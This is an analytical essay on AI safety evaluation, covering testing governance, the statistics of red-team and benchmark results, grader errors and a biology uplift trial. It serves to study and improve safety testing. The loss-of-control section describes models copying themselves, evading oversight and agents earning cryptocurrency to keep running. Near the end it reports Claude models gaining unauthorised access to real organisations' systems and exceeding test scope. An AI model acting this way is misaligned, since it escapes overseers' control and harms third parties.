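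Qiao and colleagues propose sorting risks by urgency and by how widespread, lasting and reversible the harm could be. For frequent but fairly local harm, such as many kinds of fraud, the priority is a quick response. They want governments to monitor harm that develops slowly, as with changes in employment, and adjust. For urgent risks whose harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend that developers run dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

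This scheme is more useful than a general call for caution because it shows where to spend a limited testing budget. However, it has no numerical boundaries between groups, so two governments could agree with it and still treat the same model differently.

### Better tests

Casper and Mindermann give the most detailed advice on the tests themselves. They want evaluation reports to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. They also want reports to include the assumptions that connect the model's behaviour in the test to a real risk. Without such a record, GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would seem contradictory.

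Their research priorities include harder cyber tests, safety tests in many languages, and better ways to find abilities that a model rarely shows. In biology, they want uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Before the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, they want testers to deliberately retrain it for harm, because testing only the original version would miss what an attacker could turn it into. They consider better tests of dangerous capabilities urgent enough to matter within months.

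Another priority is assessing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Casper and Mindermann divide the problem into parts that researchers can measure. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself, evade oversight, acquire money and computing power, or carry out cyberattacks. They can then study how often and under what conditions it uses these abilities.

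Casper and Mindermann note that a model that copies itself in a laboratory has shown one of the abilities needed to escape control, which is far from showing that it could do so in practice. They describe the assessment of loss of control as closer to prediction than to an empirical science. They also want researchers to define clear red lines, since a developer cannot tell from a list of worrying abilities when to stop.

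The documents differ on how close loss of control is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for it. In July Casper and Mindermann still considered those abilities insufficient, but pointed to agents that had earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They wrote that scientists now have credible fears of AI systems spreading online like an invasive species. Qiao and colleagues go furthest in their advice, asking developers to proceed cautiously with work that could lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until they have established adequate safety and control.

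In their advice on ordinary testing, Qiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with making results comparable. The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the benchmark, the red-team task and how the evaluator classifies risks. They recommend that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only later consider accepting one another's results. They also want evaluators to distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's separate tests of Mythos and Fable do something similar for a single model.

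The UN panel reports that evaluators are moving from fixed question sets to tests in which an AI system carries out tasks in a changing environment. These tests are harder to memorise but more expensive to build, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Evaluators also increasingly keep their test questions private so that the answers do not end up in training data, but this makes comparison harder because outsiders cannot easily check the questions.

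### Outside evaluators

The UN panel's strongest statement about testing is that, without the kind of rigorous independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies largely design the methods used to judge their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel does not prescribe policy, but its statement reads as a clear argument for independent testing.

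The California Frontier AI Working Group openly recommended third-party risk assessments, calling them "essential" for a more complete evidence base, as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group also argued that these assessments, combined with transparency, could lead companies to compete on safety.

Outside researchers who test a model for dangerous answers without the developer's invitation can look just like attackers, and may lose access for breaking the company's terms of use. According to the National Law Review, the California group found that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers". The group recommended a safe harbour to protect people who test in good faith, similar to the one that outside cybersecurity testers have.

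A safe harbour makes it less risky to test a model, but it does not give evaluators access to the model's internals. To provide that access, Casper and Mindermann recommend secure evaluation infrastructure, which would ideally be "double-blind". The evaluator could test the model without being able to take its weights, which would protect the developer's property. The developer could not see exactly which tests the evaluator ran, so it could not prepare the model for them.

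According to Casper and Mindermann, academics now broadly agree that deeper access allows more thorough scrutiny, and that the necessary methods are known to be possible. Researchers still have to work out which tests need which level of access, and engineers have to build systems efficient enough to use.

Qiao and colleagues propose verifying companies' safety claims at three levels. A reviewer would first compare the company's commitments with its records, then test how the model and the system around it behave. The third level is technical verification, such as using features of computer chips to confirm what the chips have run. They want companies to provide suitable conditions for evaluation while protecting confidential information, and they want evaluators to disclose their uncertainties and conflicts of interest.

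Many countries would struggle to follow this advice. Qiao and colleagues assessed the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing, and about a fifth had them for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

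These figures probably give a rough picture of where capacity is lacking, but they depend on what countries publish, and arrangements that exist on paper may not work well. The sample includes 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, so the study does not apply its results to the rest of the world.

### After the release

Most of the documents recommend that testing continue while people use a system. The United Nations panel lists three sources of information: anonymised usage data, incident reports and what users say happened to them. Developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. They also cannot see how people use open-weight models that they have downloaded and run privately, which strengthens the case for testing such models thoroughly before release.

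The California group recommended that developers be required to report AI incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. The government would run the reporting system, as it does in aviation and healthcare. The group thought this might not require new AI-specific powers, which makes the proposal easier to adopt than a new regulator.

Qiao and colleagues add that evaluators should review major updates and repeat their tests after a developer fixes a problem. They also want companies to share near misses. Sharing them can alert a company to an attack that failed on another company's model before the same attack succeeds on its own.

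The California group wanted developers to disclose more about their risks, security practices and pre-release assessments. Bengio and colleagues write that secrecy can protect trade secrets and make a model more secure, but can also hide bad practice. Publishing a jailbreak lets other developers fix the same weakness, but it also lets attackers exploit that weakness until it is fixed.

### How much the agreement is worth

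The five main documents either recommend independent testing or give reasons for it, but they are not independent of one another. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Mindermann advised its chair. Bommasani and Singer, who are listed first on the California report, also belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* when it warns about relying on developers' goodwill.

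This is not surprising in a small field and doesn't make the advice wrong, but it means that their agreement counts for much less than five separate pieces of evidence would. Better evidence would come from checking whether developers that accept outside testing release fewer dangerous models or fix more weaknesses than those that do not.

The advice is least detailed on what should happen after a bad result. Casper and Mindermann list how to use audit findings in decisions as a topic for further research. Qiao and colleagues want evaluation findings to lead to repairs and, where necessary, tighter limits on deployment, but they do not specify a score that would require either. Casper and Mindermann also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

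The table sets out the advice that recurs most often, with the main disagreements and gaps.

| Advice | Who supports it, and in what form | Disagreement or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Qiao and colleagues recommend it for urgent risks of widespread, lasting harm. Casper and Mindermann want harder tests, including of open-weight models retrained for harm. | Bengio and colleagues describe the practice without recommending it, and find that it has become less reliable. |
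| Use outside evaluators | Bommasani and colleagues call third-party assessment essential. The United Nations panel warns of dependence on developers' goodwill. | California's safe harbour protects individual testers, while Qiao and colleagues emphasise coordinated verification. |
| Give adequate access | Casper and Mindermann want secure infrastructure for deeper testing. Qiao and colleagues ask companies to provide suitable conditions. | Which tests need which level of access is still an open question. |
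| Standardise methods | Qiao and colleagues want comparable test conditions. Casper and Mindermann want full records of each set-up. | Private test questions prevent memorisation but make results harder to compare. |
| Keep testing after release | Qiao and colleagues want new tests after fixes and reviews after major updates. The UN panel lists ways to monitor real use. | Developers cannot monitor open-weight models that people run privately. |
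| Publish results | Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure of assessments made before release. Qiao and colleagues want records of findings and remaining risks. | Developers and governments still have to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. |

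## How much can a test result prove?

A test in which a model does nothing harmful shows that harm is probably rarer than some rate, which depends mainly on the number of trials. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low. When a test consists of many similar trials, statistics can estimate how high the risk could still be.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose the bookshop owner's chatbot gives away the murderer in one conversation out of a hundred. If she reads one conversation, she has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If she reads two, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. In general, if a harm occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n.

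If 1% of conversations contain a spoiler, the owner has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations and just under a 5% chance of seeing none in 299. If she sees none in 299, either the true rate is below 1% or she has been unusually lucky.

Rarer harms need proportionally more trials. To meet the same 5% standard, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a popular public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure.

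A tester can also use a clean result to estimate the highest rate of harmful answers that is reasonably consistent with it. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For 520 clean trials, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At a rate just under this limit, a million such requests a day would still produce more than 5,000 harmful answers.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

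Kaur's main calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, H₁, the model causes harm at an unacceptable rate, pᵤ. Under the second, H₀, it does so at a lower, acceptable rate, pₛ. Before the test, the tester gives some odds on H₁ against H₀, written O₀. If the two seem equally likely, O₀ is 1. After n clean trials, the new odds are O₁ = O₀ × Λ₀, where

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]^n.

Λ₀ is a likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result if the model is unacceptable divided by the chance of one if the model is acceptable. The subscript 0 stands for zero failures. If Λ₀ is 1, a clean result is no evidence either way. The closer Λ₀ is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable.

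If a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable and 0.5% is acceptable, a model with the unacceptable rate has about a 25% chance of passing all 138 prompts, compared with 50% for a model with the acceptable rate. A clean result therefore halves the odds that the model is unacceptable. A clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts cuts those odds by a factor of almost 14.

If both rates are ten times smaller, 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59% at the first rate and 77% at the second, so Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the model was unacceptable would now put it at 44%.

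When the rates are small, Λ₀ depends almost entirely on n multiplied by the gap between them. To halve the odds, this product has to be about 0.69, so a tester who can run 100,000 trials can detect a gap of about 0.69 in 100,000. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the unacceptable rate is then about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that developers should then stop making the benchmark larger and look for other kinds of evidence.

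The higher the stakes, the smaller Λ₀ needs to be. Kaur sets the target at 1 / (L × O₀), where L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts with even odds (O₀ = 1) needs Λ₀ to be 0.01 or less. This takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, which is practical, but 92,097 if the rate is 0.01%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

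If exactly one of the n trials produces harm, the tester multiplies the odds by a different ratio:

Λ₁ = (pᵤ / pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]^(n − 1).

The first part comes from the failure, which raises the odds that the model is unacceptable because an unacceptable model is more likely to fail. The second part comes from the other trials, which were clean and so lower those odds. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into multipliers. The acceptable failure rate is always half the unacceptable one.

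| Unacceptable rate | Failures expected at that rate | A clean result multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

For a harm that happens once in 10,000 trials, almost any model will get through 520 prompts without a failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the model is acceptable. A single failure nearly doubles the odds that it is unacceptable. If an unacceptable model should produce the harm about five times in 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13%.

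A clean result can outweigh a failure even when the failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. If an unacceptable model's failure rate is above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is such evidence, because an unacceptable model would probably have failed more often. In the top two rows of the table, both results lower the odds that the model is unacceptable, and the clean one lowers them further.

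In these comparisons, a single failure can at most double the odds, because the unacceptable rate is only twice the acceptable one. It can raise the odds much more when the question is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all. A clean result tells testers little about that, because a model that succeeds very rarely will usually look the same as one that never can. But if testers can check suspicious outputs with a method that confirms every real success and only one false alarm in 20, an output that passes multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 20. Kaur warns against comparing such a figure with the 0.77 for a clean benchmark, since the two figures relate to different questions.

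### Why a high attack success rate can mean little

The rates discussed so far depend on the tester's method as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces them with q₁, the chance that a given method elicits harm from an unacceptable model, and q₀, the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one.

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one-ninth. This divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. On a benchmark where unacceptable models fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones fail 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

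A second campaign also succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. A failure therefore lowers the odds that a model is unacceptable by only a third, and a success raises them by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Even five independent failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If the second campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, neither result would change the odds.

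Knowing only that an attack works against 90% of unacceptable models is not enough to tell these campaigns apart. The rates are made up for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can measure q₁ by trying their method on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that testers already know is acceptable.

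### Testing the assumptions

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in the finding that skilled attacks can be worth more than large benchmarks. But the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check it. Kaur doesn't claim it is new and traces the central result to a 1983 medical paper on how to interpret trials in which nothing goes wrong. The assumptions are more open to question.

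Real prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 that the 5% standard requires at a harm rate of 1%.

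The problem is worse for human red teams. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt. Few developers have the resources for many such trials.

Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule. If testers switch to a stricter grader that flags borderline answers, they will count more failures, perhaps enough to measure a rare harm. This helps only if borderline answers are a good guide to the harm the testers care about.

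How much a test result can prove also depends on which hypotheses are compared. In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. If a 1% rate were instead compared with a rate of zero, a clean result on AdvBench would make the odds about 186 times lower instead of 14. For a 0.1% rate, the same change would lower Λ₀ only from 0.77 to 0.59, so Kaur's pessimism about rare harms would still be justified.

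All of these calculations also assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, which may be false if it recognises the test.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on another try. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested several models by sampling three answers to each prompt. It found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and most of the models looked about equally safe.

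Test results can change greatly when a model answers each request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. The higher figures count a request even if it worked only once in 10,000 tries, so they don't measure an ordinary user's chance of getting a harmful answer. They are more relevant to an attacker, who can keep repeating a request.

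Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt requires a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it by altering the model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, then calculating how much less likely the original model is to give each one. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's harm rate is then 50% divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000.

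With this method, called importance sampling, Angell and colleagues could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the unaltered model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. The method partly avoids Kaur's limit, which applies to trials on the unaltered model. It requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate will be poor if the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

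Another approach is to forecast failures that have not happened yet. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including harmful ones that it does not give. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt and extended the trend among the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger set. When it used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

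A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much more useful than knowing only that 900 prompts produced no failure. However, it relies on only ten prompts and assumes that the test prompts are representative of what users will send.

### When two success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these claims lack support. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates stand for comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

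Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, and an automated scorer then picked the most promising answer for grading. The older attack had one answer graded per request. By the formula for clean trials, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They liken the study's comparison to judging a new medicine by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

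The same study also put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries.

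Counting an attack's best result from many tries is reasonable, since a real attacker can try many times, but comparing that result with a rival attack's single try is misleading.

The second condition fails when the requests are not harmful. The same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model that answers the others may raise the success rate without doing anything wrong.

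Red teaming can still find weaknesses despite these limits. A team that discovers a working jailbreak has learned something useful even if it does not know how often the jailbreak works.

### Would another red team find the same thing?

A second team might not look for the same risks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of earlier exercises, found that specialists, academics and company staff chose different risks from other teams and explored them in more detail. The number of rounds also varied. Some organisations tested once, while others used the first round to decide what to investigate next. The survey found no standard for disclosing such details, so readers often cannot tell why two exercises disagree. It does not isolate the effect of each choice.

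Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, isolated one choice, the instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran every attack against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

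Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. More specific instructions sometimes worked less well. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they named the manufacture of the poison ricin.

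The kind of harm the red team was looking for mattered almost as much as the model it was attacking. On average, changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model altered them by a factor of 1.31. The findings on examples and definitions are less certain, because the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. All the attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

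### Graders that disagree

In large exercises, researchers usually have an automated grader decide whether each attack worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such graders on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. The success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader.

All eight graders classed 918 answers as failed attacks and ten as successful ones. Their verdicts differed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had judged to be successes. Two of the graders ranked the two models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. The human annotations showed little difference, 4.2% for Llama-2 and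 5.0% for Llama-3, but they all came from one person, the paper's first author.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When Llama-3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two graders flagged it as violent and two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements come from plain mistakes. OpenAI's tool looked only at the answer and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one grader's five-point scale, it was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% counting only 5s.

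Chouldechova and colleagues show how such mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a grader reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, the true rate is 50% for both models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. With the first model, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports 46%. With the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and it reports 60%.

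When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Measuring rare harms therefore requires a very accurate grader as well as a very large number of trials.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that automated graders are far from accurate enough. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did little better than chance. Attacks that rely on many tries gained the most from such errors, because each try gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected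 for false alarms.

These results are for hard cases, because the sample left out every answer that the initial grader had passed as safe, including the many plain refusals that most graders would recognise. The study therefore does not show that graders in general are right only half the time, and it cannot show how many harmful answers they miss.

### Missing error bars

An error bar shows the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. To calculate one, a reader needs at least the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur checked nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025, and found both exact numbers for only one result. None of the documents reported how strongly the answers were correlated. Kaur describes this review as preliminary, and it does not cover the latest system cards.

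In Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, the model gave a worrying response to four of 328 prompts, which puts the true rate between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. The range therefore applies to the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer, while a user would want to know the share of answers that are harmful.

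Comparing models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

Error bars account for chance but not for a biased grader. When Wan and colleagues compared two Llama models using OpenAI's moderation tool as the grader, the gap between them was statistically significant, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. But most of the extra "successes" the tool counted for Llama-3 were refusals.

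## Do test results predict what a model does in the world?

A developer can run thousands of trials with an accurate grader and still learn little about how a model will behave once people use it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results before release and what happens in real use. They give three reasons for it: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, good scores do not reliably lead to good performance in real use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

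Test results can underestimate or overestimate the risk a model poses in the world. The model may do harm that no test predicted, or it may be much less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Suppose the bookshop owner tests whether her chatbot can work out the murderer from the clues in a novel by giving it multiple-choice questions with four suspects each. A chatbot that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. One that always picks the least suspicious character may do better without using the clues. Bengio and colleagues warn that such shortcuts inflate scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. They add that outsiders often find it hard to judge a benchmark's quality, because its makers may rely on undisclosed data or on measures nobody has validated.

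The chatbot's training data may also have included a review that names the murderer. Testers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers were in the training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it is a poor guide to how the chatbot would do with a novel published after its training.

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models fix real faults in open-source software and automated tests check the repairs. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. It was contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on some of its problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

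Leaked answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. Imagine two models that can each solve 60 out of 100 unfamiliar problems. For a tenth of the problems, spread evenly through the set, the tests accept only the official solution. The first model has seen none of the problems and scores 54. The second has memorised the official solutions to 20 of them, so it passes all 20. It solves 48 of the other 80, and the tests accept about 43 of those solutions. Its total is 63, nine points higher than the first model's, although the two are equally able.

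A benchmark also becomes less useful when most models score close to the maximum, which Bengio and colleagues call saturation. The scores then no longer distinguish one model from another.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable. A model that knows more may do better on a test of truthfulness, for example, even if its developer has done nothing to make it safer. The same knowledge could make it more helpful to an attacker. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such general improvements as progress on safety.

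### Good scores that do not carry over

Even a benchmark that measures one ability well may miss harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to hold the warmer models back.

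Bengio and colleagues take this to mean that some harms appear only after release. The study seems to support a narrower conclusion, that the usual benchmarks missed these errors. The researchers found them by testing, so a developer who had thought to look for them could have caught them before release.

Bengio and colleagues' other example comes from a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is much better evidence than a few anecdotes, but they do not say how often the unsafe responses occurred. Without that rate, and a comparable one for human staff, it is hard to tell how misleading the benchmark scores were.

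### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on biology tests may overstate the danger. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as human experts on a set of virology questions, but answering questions is different from helping a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI provides that help.

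The participants were 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Each worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy.

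The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The participants had goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

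The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that AI made people worse at the work. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

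Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks proved far harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

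Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

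*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and then test whether they can rule it out. A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule it out, because a small trial may miss a large effect. The paper's example of a worrying uplift is a fivefold improvement. The trial is fairly reassuring by that standard, since both ranges end well below five. A smaller uplift could still matter if many people were trying to make a weapon.

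Several things may explain why the models helped less than their question scores would suggest. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier use does not seem to have helped, as people who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

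The trial cannot establish what current models would do. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. A newer model may make fewer mistakes or supply information a beginner did not think to ask for. People may also have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who succeeded at every task might have failed at a real project.

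Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, relies largely on question sets, agent tasks and expert opinion. The trial gives some reason to think that such evidence overstates what beginners can achieve. But the trial was small and used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1, so dismissing the judgement because of it would be a mistake. Repeating the trial with current models and several hundred people would be the best way to resolve the disagreement.

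### Failures nobody was testing for

Testers can design a test only for a failure they have thought of. Bengio and colleagues mention that safeguards which blocked a harmful request have failed when someone rephrased it in the past tense. Others have failed in languages that were rare in the training data. Testers can easily check for such a weakness once they know about it, but they cannot list every weakness in advance.

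*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet.

Anthropic had trouble finding all the incidents. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. It did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding no other cases as serious.

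The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

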